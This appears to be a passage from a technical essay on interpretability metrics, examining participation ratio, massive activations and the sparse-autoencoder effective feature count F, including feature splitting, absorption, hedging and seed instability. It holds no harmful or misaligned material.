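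Uncertainty intervals need care for the same reason. The usual bootstrap draws P inputs from the original sample with replacement, so some inputs appear more than once. Reblitz-Richardson rejects it because the duplicates bias the PR downwards. If the true PR is 100, the approximate formula gives 71 for a sample of 240 texts but only 55 for a typical bootstrap sample, because duplication doubles the contribution of self-pairs. The alternative, subsampling, avoids duplicates by drawing fewer texts without replacement. But a smaller sample also lowers the PR, and half of the 240 texts would again give 55. Subsampling therefore needs either the corrected estimator or an interval adjusted for the smaller sample size.

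A column-shuffle reference gives a rough idea of how high the PR could have been. It shuffles each neuron's values across the inputs separately, which preserves every variance but destroys the correlations, and then recalculates the PR. At the control token before the answer, OLMo's PR of 14.7 was 6.6% of its shuffled value, so the shuffled value was about 223. A sample of 240 texts cannot give a PR above 239, so the sample size largely determined the reference. With many more texts, the shuffled value would probably rise a lot while OLMo's own PR hardly changed. The percentage supports the conclusion that neurons are strongly correlated at that token, but it is only comparable between measurements with similar numbers of inputs.

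### One large coordinate can hide the rest

If a single neuron or other coordinate holds a share s of the total variance T, one diagonal entry of C is sT. The sum of squared entries is then at least $s^2T^2$, so

$$\text{PR} \le \frac{T^2}{s^2T^2} = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

A coordinate with half the variance therefore limits the PR to at most 4, regardless of the other coordinates. If the other half is spread equally over 100 independent coordinates, the PR is 3.96 and the effective rank is 20. A dominant coordinate and small samples both distort the effective rank less than the PR, but noise distorts it far more.

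Many language models have such coordinates, because a few of their activations, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, while models without them needed hundreds of directions.

Reblitz-Richardson found that a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the highest-variance coordinate in OLMo-3-7B accounted for only 1.4%. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation (standardizing) greatly changed the participation ratio (PR).

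| Model | Share of largest coordinate | Limit from that share | Raw PR | Standardized PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 9.8 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | about 5,100 | 43 | 94 |

The raw values for Qwen and Llama are well below the limits, so the largest coordinate alone cannot explain them. A PR of 1.5 means a single direction holds at least two thirds of the variance. If all the figures describe the same activations, that direction must involve several coordinates that vary together.

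These measurements come from one research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves independent replication to future work. *Model Internal Sleuthing* supports the general pattern but found no unusually large activations in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in the table. The studies may differ because they sampled different tokens. Massive activations occur mainly at particular positions, and Reblitz-Richardson found no distortion from them in Llama at the control token before the answer.

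### Does standardizing correct the measure?

Standardizing gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so the covariance matrix becomes the matrix of correlations $r_{ij}$ and the formula becomes

$$\text{PR}_{\text{std}} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2}$$

The PR of standardized activations depends only on how strongly the coordinates correlate with one another, while the raw PR also depends on how much each one varies. Standardizing can make the result worse. In the noise example, suppose the ten true directions coincide with ten of the neurons. Standardizing then gives the 990 neurons of pure noise the same variance as the ten neurons with a signal, and the PR rises from 39 to 1,000.

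The standardized PR also depends on the choice of axes. For the two neurons with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, standardizing leaves the PR at 1.22. Rotating the same points by 45 degrees gives the neurons variances of 9 and 1 with no correlation. The raw PR is still 1.22, but the standardized PR is now 2. Gupta claims that effective rank is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, which would include standardizing. The rotated points are a counterexample, because stretching one axis changes the eigenvalues and so changes both effective rank and the PR.

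Massive activations may be useful to the network rather than a defect. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they occur only because the main channel has too many functions, by giving small language models a protected channel reserved for their answers. The models recreated massive activations inside the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made them larger. The paper takes this as evidence that massive activations serve a function. If so, the raw PR correctly reflects that most of the variance lies along very few directions. But a coordinate can be useful to the network without representing more than the others do, and its large variance is not a good reason to let it hide the others in the dimension estimate.

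The standardized PR is therefore the more informative measure of representational complexity when a few coordinates dominate and there is little noise. Rescaling coordinates does not change how many dimensions the activations occupy, so without noise both versions are lower limits on the number of features, and the higher one is more useful. Comparisons should report both. OLMo ranks above Llama in both columns of the table, but its lead is a factor of 29 in one and only 6% in the other, so the table supports the ranking but not the size of the lead.

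Another option is to remove the dominant coordinates and leave the rest at their original scale. Reblitz-Richardson does this for any coordinate with more than 5% of the variance, as a check on standardizing. The two methods gave opposite results in a test of how much a direction associated with refusing requests overlapped with a group of directions for moral concepts. The overlap was higher than that of control directions after standardizing (0.20 against 0.10), but lower after removing the large coordinates (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises trusting neither method and measuring again at a different token position or with a different prompt format.

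## Measuring effective features with a sparse autoencoder

Unlike effective dimension, F can exceed a layer's width, because Bereska and colleagues compute it from SAE latents, which usually outnumber the layer's neurons several times over. Calculating F from a trained SAE takes only a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an input with activations $x$, a list of N numbers, the SAE's encoder computes D latent activations:

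$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction in activation space. The encoder measures how far $x$ extends along that direction, adds a constant from $b$ and applies the ReLU. A negative constant therefore keeps a latent at zero unless $x$ extends far enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one for each latent:

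$$x' = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i$$

With the sparsity penalty included, the training loss for one input is

$$\|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Bereska and colleagues tie the weights, so each latent uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. They typically set D to 4N and λ to 0.1. They chose this simple design for clarity, although its reconstruction is slightly worse. The measure would also work with other SAE designs, though F depends on the dictionary size, the penalty and the random seed.

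### From latent activations to F and ψ

Suppose a layer has three neurons and its SAE has six latents. Five inputs produce these latent activations:

| Latent | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
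| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A latent's activation share is its total divided by the total for all latents, which is 20 here. With $z_{i,s}$ for the activation of latent i on input s, the three formulas are

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s z_{i,s}}{\sum_j \sum_s z_{j,s}}, \qquad F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

The entropy of the shares in the table is 1.471, so F is 4.35. Dividing by three neurons gives a ψ of 1.45.

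Latents 2 and 3 have the same share, although one is strongly active on a single input and the other weakly active on four, so F does not reflect this difference. Summing before calculating the entropy also matters. Calculating an effective number for each input separately gives values between 1.9 and 2.9, which measure how many latents are active at once rather than how many the layer uses overall.

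The totals are comparable only if the latents share a scale. An SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights could double a latent's activations and halve the length of its decoder direction without changing the reconstruction. Doing this to latent 2 would lower F to 4.24. Tied weights prevent this rescaling. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) prevents it by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. For an SAE with neither restriction, a simple fix is to multiply each latent's activations by the length of its decoder direction before adding them up.

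Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, require a further decision about what counts as a sample. Such a layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, so its output is a grid with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. Bereska and colleagues treat the channel values at each position as a separate sample and take N to be the number of channels. A hundred images with a 14-by-14 grid then give 19,600 samples. A latent that detects edges in fifty places counts as one latent with a large total rather than as fifty features. Large objects therefore count for more. A latent for sky that is active at 150 positions gets 75 times the share of an equally strong latent for an eye that covers two. Neighbouring positions also tend to look alike, so the samples contain much less variety than 19,600 independent samples would.

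### How many inputs are enough

F is usually too low when the sample is small, because some rare latents have not been active. If we add the inputs in the table one at a time, F goes from 1.89 to 2.62, 3.59, 3.50 and 4.35. The last increase comes from latent 4, which none of the earlier inputs activated. Five inputs are too few here. The usual check is to plot F against the number of inputs and add inputs until the curve is flat.

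Bereska and colleagues report that F levels off on Pythia-70M after about 20,000 samples, which is probably on the order of two million tokens. Each sample is a text of up to 512 characters from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and every token in it contributes to the totals. The method needs little storage because it keeps only a running total for each latent.

The evidence for the plateau is weaker than it sounds. The paper's appendix describes a sample of 20,000 texts, shuffled with three random seeds. If those were all the texts, the curve ends about where the plateau is supposed to begin, and larger samples would be needed to show that F has leveled off. The 20,000 figure is also specific to this model and these SAEs, so a new measurement needs its own curve. Even a flat curve does not show that the inputs were representative. On a sample of only legal contracts, F could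 level off early at a value far too low for the model as a whole, which is why Bereska and colleagues recommend inputs that resemble the training data.

### The Pythia-70M counts

Marks and colleagues trained the Pythia-70M SAEs on about two billion tokens. They trained one SAE for the output of each MLP (a block that processes each token separately), one for the output of each attention block (which moves information between tokens) and one for the residual stream after each layer (the running sum to which the blocks add their outputs). The activations at all of these locations have 512 dimensions, and each SAE has 64 times as many latents.

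Bereska and colleagues give two different values of F for the MLP with the highest count.

| Quantity for "MLP 1" | Number | Divided by 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 32,768 | 64 |
| Latents active at least once | 21,000 | 41 |
| F, according to a figure caption | 10,000 | 20 |
| F, according to the text | 5,600 | 11 |

The text also states that this layer reaches "20× compression", which matches the caption's 10,000 but not the text's own 5,600. The paper does not explain the difference. Either value puts ψ far above 1, but any estimate of this layer's effective features per neuron could be wrong by a factor of almost two. The SAEs are public and the calculation takes little compute, so recomputing F is the best way to resolve the discrepancy. Until then, it is safest to quote both numbers.

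The appendix numbers the layers from 0 to 5, so "MLP 1" is probably the model's second MLP. The 512 "neurons" are the coordinates of the MLP's output. This SAE does not take the MLP's 2,048 hidden neurons as input.

The plain count of active latents depends heavily on the amount of text. Marks and colleagues found that 44% of the latents for MLP 1, or about 14,400, were active at least once in a batch of only 512 tokens. Bereska and colleagues used a much larger sample and found 21,000, and more text would presumably raise the count further. F is less sensitive to sample size because a latent that is active once in two million tokens has almost no share.

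Across the whole model, Bereska and colleagues found that F was highest in the MLPs, lower in the residual stream and lowest in the attention blocks. They consider this consistent with the idea that MLPs store knowledge while attention routes it. But F could be low in attention either because attention outputs are less varied or because training left more of the attention latents unused. In quality checks by Marks and colleagues, only 12% to 20% of the attention latents were ever active in a batch of 512 tokens, compared with 25% to 44% of the MLP latents. Coverage also differs between layers. The SAE for MLP 1 explains 85% of the variance in that layer's output and the one for MLP 2 explains 99%, and F omits the unexplained part.

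### Is F a number of neurons?

Shannon's source coding theorem is about the length of messages, so it does not support the claim by Bereska and colleagues that F is the fewest neurons needed for interference-free encoding. A related result suggests that F is better understood as the effective size of an alphabet. If someone repeatedly draws a unit of activation at random and reports which latent it came from, using the shares in the worked example, where F is 4.35, then over a long run of n draws nearly all the probability falls on about $4.35^n$ sequences. A source with 4.35 equally likely symbols would produce the same number, if such a source could exist.

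The number of neurons needed to represent an alphabet depends on the code, so converting an effective number of symbols into a number of neurons assumes that each effective symbol takes up one neuron. If only one of the five active latents could occur at a time, a single neuron could indicate which one by taking a value from 1 to 5. Three on-off neurons would also suffice, since they have eight possible states. If the latents can occur in any combination, a linear readout without interference needs one neuron per latent, as in the earlier example with four features. The number of neurons is then the plain count of active latents, not F.

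Part of the claim about neurons is correct. F is never larger than the number of active latents, so a layer with fewer than F neurons has more active latents than dimensions, and some of their directions must overlap. A ψ above 1 therefore establishes superposition if the latents match real features, but a ψ below 1 does not rule it out. For example, suppose a layer has six neurons and ten latents, one with a share of 0.55 and nine with 0.05 each. F is 5.35 and ψ is 0.89, but some directions still overlap because ten directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions.

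F also doesn't capture how bad the interference is, because an input causes more interference when it contains several overlapping features at once, and the totals don't record which latents were active together. In the worked example, F would still be 4.35 if every input activated exactly one latent. Sparsity made overlapping directions worthwhile in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since given this more rigorous support by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error in such networks. The bounds are tight when the inputs are very sparse.

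Without the extra premise, F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy as the observed shares. It measures how widely activation spreads across the dictionary. Bereska and colleagues come close to this interpretation when they call F an effective alphabet size in their discussion of limitations. ψ is then this spread relative to the layer's width, and a value of 1 has no special status in the theorem.

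An alphabet size is a good proxy for representational complexity only if the alphabet is related to the network's features. Bereska and colleagues list four assumptions that link the two and acknowledge that real networks violate them. They expect the measure to work best when latents are sparse and similar in importance, and to get worse when importance is extremely skewed. In Pythia-70M, they found that latent totals follow a power law, with a few very large totals and a long tail of tiny ones, so the model is not an ideal case for the measure.

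### Latents match features

The first assumption is that each latent corresponds to exactly one feature of the network. Feature splitting violates it. Less obviously, the sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose every input has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and the layer represents these 20 features along perpendicular directions of length 1. For a blue square, the SAE could set a "blue" latent and a "square" latent to 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between the two directions could reconstruct the input just as well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which makes the penalty about 30% lower. A negative constant in the encoder can keep this latent at zero for blue circles and red squares.

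If the dictionary is large enough, the loss is therefore lower with 100 combined latents than with the 20 real features. If all combinations are equally common, F would be 100 instead of 20. The forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* demonstrates this kind of error in networks with two hidden dimensions.

SAEs can also miss features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues conclude from a theoretical analysis in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features, because some shrink and others vanish.

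### Features combine linearly

The method also assumes that each feature has a direction and that activations are sums of these directions. The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier does not fit this assumption. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, the directions for Monday and Wednesday add up to a vector that points in Tuesday's direction, so the layer cannot express "Monday and Wednesday" by adding the two.

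Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They point out that these features are still linear in the sense that they occupy a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space, but each feature does not have a single direction. They also explain why an SAE is likely to use many latents for such a feature. Two latents could reconstruct a day that lies between them, but both would have to be active, and the penalty is lower if each day has a latent that points straight at it. With seven such latents, the days of the week contribute to the count as if they were seven features, though one could reasonably count them as one or two.

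Recent work makes it less clear whether seven latents are too many for the days of the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's representation of the day around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed rapidly between them. Engels and colleagues had reported that mentioning a time of day shifts the representation towards a neighbouring day, which suggests a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. That would make seven latents a fair description, although the states are still alternatives,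 more like seven values of one variable than seven independent features.

One such feature hardly affects F. If seven equal latents together hold a share s of a layer's activation, merging them into one divides F by $7^s$, so merging weekday latents that hold 0.7% would lower F by about 1.4%. The problem becomes serious only if multi-dimensional features account for much of the layer's activation.

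### Magnitude reflects importance

Activation shares give a latent with large activations more weight, which makes sense if large activations indicate important features. Bereska and colleagues argue that SAE training guarantees this. Let $r_i$ be the part of the activations that the other latents leave unexplained. They state that the best activation for latent i is

$$z_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,|d_i \cdot r_i|$$

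and conclude that it measures the latent's marginal contribution to the reconstruction. But this formula does not follow from their loss. For a direction of length 1, the terms that involve $z_i$ are $z_i^2 - 2z_i\,(d_i \cdot r_i) + \lambda z_i$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z_i = d_i \cdot r_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or zero if that is negative. The penalty thus subtracts the same amount from every active latent instead of dividing them all by λ, and weak latents lose proportionally more. With λ at 0.1, an activation that should be 1 becomes 0.95, one that should be 0.1 becomes 0.05, and anything below 0.05 disappears.

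A latent's activation is also not proportional to its contribution to the reconstruction. Removing latent i while the others stay fixed increases the squared error by $z_i^2 + \lambda z_i$. An activation of 2 therefore reduces the error almost four times as much as an activation of 1, but adds only twice as much to the latent's total activation. A latent's activation share is exactly the fraction of the total sparsity penalty that it incurs.

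A latent's contribution to the reconstruction is different from its importance to the network. Marks and colleagues measure importance by changing a latent's activation and recording the effect on the model's output. A common approximation of this effect multiplies the change in activation by the output's sensitivity to that latent, but F does not include sensitivity. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 and each unit moves the output by 0.01, while another has an activation of 1 and each unit moves the output by 0.5. Switching off the second has five times the effect, but its share is only a tenth as large. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues could eliminate the model's ability to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" by disabling a few of the latents they had identified as responsible. F gives those latents the same weight as any others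 with the same total activation.

### Features contribute independently

Finally, the entropy formula treats each latent's contribution as separate from the rest, but latents can be redundant. If a latent for HTML tags and a latent for angle brackets are always active together, the second provides no extra information, but F still counts both. Other features provide information only in combination. In one of the tasks Bereska and colleagues use for testing, a network has to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. The answer depends on all four bits, and any three give no information about it. The formula can't capture this because it uses only the total activation of each latent.

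Bereska and colleagues tried to correct for latents that occur together using the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix. They gave up because they believed this matrix can have at most N nonzero eigenvalues, which would again limit the count to the layer's width. That limit applies to linear functions of the activations, but the ReLU in the encoder makes the latents nonlinear. The earlier example of one neuron that stores $h = f_1 - f_2$ is a counterexample. Two latents, $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, take the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). These three points do not lie on a line, so the covariance matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues even though there is only one neuron. A correction based on covariance may therefore be more practical than they thought. They propose instead measuring the mutual information between latents, or grouping latents by how often they occur together.

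## How dictionary size, sparsity and training seed change the number

Anyone who measures F has to choose a dictionary size and a sparsity penalty for the SAE, and a seed determines the SAE's random starting weights. All three can change which latents the SAE learns, and so change F, even though the network stays the same. Researchers have described three main ways in which latents fail to match features: splitting, absorption and hedging. Splitting raises F, hedging lowers it, and absorption can do either.

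### Feature splitting

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

The factor of $2^s$ given earlier for a component that splits in half has a general form, which follows from the entropy formula. A latent with share p contributes $-p \ln p$ to the entropy. If it divides into k latents with a share of p/k each, they contribute

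$$-k \cdot \frac{p}{k} \ln \frac{p}{k} = -p \ln p + p \ln k$$

When a latent with a share $p$ of all activation splits evenly into $k$ latents, the entropy rises by $p \ln k$, which multiplies F by $k^p$. For example, if a latent with a tenth of all activation splits evenly into eight, F is multiplied by $8^{0.1}$, an increase of about 23%. If several latents with a combined share $s$ each split evenly into $k$, F is multiplied by $k^s$, or by $k$ if every latent splits.

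This assumes the parts are equal and their activations add up to the original total. Unequal parts raise F by less. If one of the eight parts keeps 93% of the original latent's activation and the other seven get 1% each, F rises by only 4%.

Splitting may reflect real distinctions in the network, but it can also occur when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two features, each represented by a round cloud of points in a 100-dimensional space. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two at every penalty up to about 7. The extra latents presumably helped to reconstruct the random variation within each cloud. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found a property with only two values spread across at least ten latents, most of which were active on separate small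 sets of prompts with no obvious meaning.

### Absorption

Absorption affects a general feature and a more specific one that occurs only alongside it. The latent for the general feature does not activate when the specific feature is present, and the specific latent represents both features instead. Shi and colleagues found an example in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, where one latent was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. Disabling the "short" latent cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 points on its raw output scale, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Disabling the "short" latent had no such effect after the researchers removed the first-letter component from its direction.

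The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement for the same reason it favours a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents. With the feature values and directions from that example, representing an input that contains both features takes one activation of 1.41 instead of two activations of 1.

Absorption can move F either way. In the table, 50 inputs contain the general feature, and some of them also contain the specific one.

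| Inputs with the specific feature | Totals with accurate latents | F | Totals after absorption | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 50 and 10 | 1.57 | 40 and 14.1 | 1.78 |
| 40 of 50 | 50 and 40 | 1.99 | 10 and 56.6 | 1.53 |

In this setting, absorption raises F if the specific feature is present on less than about 56% of the general feature's inputs. The word "short" makes up a small fraction of the words beginning with S, so absorption probably raises F more often than it lowers it.

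Absorption requires different encoder and decoder directions, because the general latent must stay inactive on inputs that contain the specific feature but still write its own direction when it fires. Bereska and colleagues tie the encoder and decoder weights together and note that this can prevent absorption. SAEs with separate weights lack this protection. In the tests that Shi and colleagues review, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. Those tests covered only first-letter spelling and relied on three hand-set thresholds, so the trend is more informative than the 35% figure.

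### Hedging and concepts that occur together

If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that often occur together into one latent. This is called hedging, and it lowers F because the merged features count as one.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) works out exactly when merging two concepts into one latent is better than dropping one, using a small example with three concepts and two latents. Each concept is either present or absent, and the concepts' directions are perpendicular. The SAE can keep separate latents for concepts j and k and drop concept i, or it can use one latent for both i and j and the other for k. The merged latent is active only when i and j are both present.

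Let $p_j$ be the probability that j occurs alone, $p_{ij}$ the probability that i and j occur without k, and so on. If both latents may be active at once, merging gives the lower reconstruction error when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

The left side is the probability that j occurs with i, and the right side is the probability that j occurs without i. Merging is therefore better when more than half of the inputs that contain j also contain i.

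For example, suppose that out of 100 inputs, 30 mention rain and an umbrella, 10 mention only an umbrella, 5 mention only rain, 40 mention only tennis and 15 mention none of these. Separate latents for "umbrella" and "tennis" miss all 35 mentions of rain. Replacing the "umbrella" latent with a merged latent for "rain and umbrella" misses only the 15 inputs that mention one without the other. It also reduces total activations from 80 to 70, so it improves both reconstruction and sparsity. F is about 2 with the merged latent but would be 2.99 if each concept had its own latent.

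Stricter sparsity makes merging more attractive. If only one latent may be active at a time, the condition becomes

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j$$

Inputs that contain concepts j and k but not i no longer count against merging, because separate latents would miss one of the two concepts on those inputs anyway.

Splitting can also pay in a dictionary this small. The SAE could use one latent for i and j together and the other for j without i, dropping k altogether. With both latents allowed to be active, this beats separate latents for j and k when

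$$p_{ij} > p_k + p_{ik} + p_{jk}$$

Features i and j must occur together without k more often than k occurs with at most one of them. Splitting can therefore be a problem in smaller dictionaries too.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Two independent concepts that are each present on 80% of inputs have no correlation, but each appears on 80% of the inputs that contain the other, which satisfies the condition for merging. The distinction matters much less for sparse features. If two concepts are each present on 1% of inputs, and each appears on half of the inputs that contain the other, their correlation is 0.495, nearly the same as their co-occurrence rate of 0.5.

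The exact inequalities depend on strong assumptions, including that the encoder and decoder have no constants and that each latent contains a concept either fully or not at all. Mencattini and colleagues present them as principles and not as a description of real SAEs. The principle still matters in practice for F because how often concepts occur together depends on the text, so SAEs trained on different text could merge different features of the same network.

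A merged latent may also describe the network correctly, even when the data contain two separate concepts. Shi and colleagues point out that the network itself may merge features that usually occur together.

### Does F level off as the dictionary grows?

If splitting continued without limit, F would mostly reflect the dictionary size. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three parity tasks, the odd-or-even kind described earlier. Each input had 12 data bits, four per task, and three more bits showing which task was active. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents, or 0.5 to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. The researchers repeated each setting with five random seeds and three SAEs per seed.

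| Sparsity penalty λ | F as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | keeps rising across all sizes tested |
| 0.1 and 1 | levels off |
| 10 | collapses, because the penalty suppresses the latents |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that F measures the network's own structure when the penalty is suitable, and that the growth at a penalty of 0.01 comes from feature splitting. The plateau at the middle penalties is evidence that F does not simply track dictionary size, since an SAE with 1,024 latents has room for a much higher F.

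But the penalty alone could produce a plateau. As derived earlier, it subtracts λ/2 from every active latent, at least when directions have length 1, so a latent that could explain only a small leftover part of the activations stays at zero. The cutoff is 0.005 at a penalty of 0.01 and 0.05 at a penalty of 0.1. Finer divisions may be available at both settings but reduce the total loss only at the lower one. The level at which F stops rising would then depend on the penalty as well as the network.

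Calling the penalties of 0.1 and 1 suitable is also somewhat circular, since the main sign that 0.01 is too weak is that F keeps growing. A flat curve is not enough to show that a penalty is suitable, because an SAE whose latents have all collapsed also produces one. In the test with two clouds, a dictionary of 1,000 latents still beat the correct dictionary of two at penalties far above 0.1, although the same λ can have a different effect on different data.

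Better evidence would be a plateau at the same height for several penalties. If F levels off near 40 at penalties of both 0.1 and 1, the network is the more likely explanation, but if it levels off at 40 for the first and 15 for the second, the penalty is setting the number. The task has no obvious target for F, since one could count three parities, 15 input bits or 48 combinations of a task with its four bits. A plateau is best treated as a minimum requirement. If F is still rising with dictionary size, its value is weak evidence about the network, but a flat curve removes only one source of error.

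A plateau on the parity tasks is also weak evidence about language models, which have far more to represent. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, all with the same sparsity penalty, and five of them show the pattern.

| Dictionary size | Average active latents per input | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
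| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The number of latents active on each input hardly changes after the first few dictionary sizes, but F could still be growing. If the dictionary doubles and each input still activates about 43 latents, the average latent is active half as often, so F can double too. Computing F for all eight SAEs would take little compute and would be a direct way to look for a plateau in a language model.

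### No dictionary size gives the definitive list

Splitting would be less of a problem if some dictionary size gave the correct list of features. Leask and colleagues looked for such a list, which they call canonical. It would have to be unique, complete and made up of features that do not divide further.

To test completeness, they compared the GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. They classed a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

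The other 879 latents resembled latents already in the smaller SAE. Adding them tended to make reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. A rise in F between the two sizes therefore reflects both new coverage and a finer division of what the smaller SAE already represented, and F alone cannot separate the two.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE to test whether its latents divide further. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction, but it explained 55% of the variance. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

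This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations, but weaker evidence about what the network represents. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions, and that the 0.7 cutoff divides a continuous range of similarities. A network might well have a separate feature for Einstein that lies near the directions for science and Germany. Either way, a larger dictionary does not simply bring F closer to a true value.

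### The sparsity level

The sparsity penalty can change F even when every latent points in the right direction. For example, suppose ten features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are present equally often but never together. Two have a value of 1 when present, and the other eight have a value of 0.1. Without a penalty, F is 5.4. A penalty of 0.1 halves the weak latents' activations but barely affects the strong ones, and F falls to 4.0. At a penalty of 0.2, the weak latents stop activating and F is 2.

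The sparsity level also affects which directions the SAE learns. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with too few active latents per input mix correlated features together, while SAEs with too many learn degenerate mixtures. They concluded that many commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. If so, a stronger sparsity penalty is a risky remedy for splitting, since it may replace split features with merged ones and give a stable F even though the latents are wrong.

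A sparsity penalty coefficient λ that works for one layer may not work for another, because its effect depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies the squared reconstruction error by four but the penalty term only by two, so the same λ has half as much influence. Leask and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00008, while Bereska and colleagues typically used 0.1. Without knowing the scale of the activations and the exact form of each loss, we can't tell from these values which SAEs were under more pressure to be sparse. The average number of active latents per input is easier to interpret.

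### Can F be stable when the latents are not?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The shared fraction was 42% for a layer of Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents per SAE, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

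Even with nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss some meaningful features.

Other SAEs are much more consistent. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues trained two GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents each, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. The matching criterion was looser because it compared only decoder directions, but the design of the SAEs probably explains more of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the kind of penalty that Bereska and colleagues use than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the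 largest latent activations and set the rest to zero. Bereska and colleagues also usually make their dictionaries four times the layer's width, the same ratio as in the GPT-2 SAEs, so their values of F may be among the more reproducible.

F can be the same across training seeds even if none of the latents are. Suppose a layer's activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE might learn three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the SAEs share no latents. Because the activations are evenly spread, both sets have the same training loss, and F is 3 in each case.
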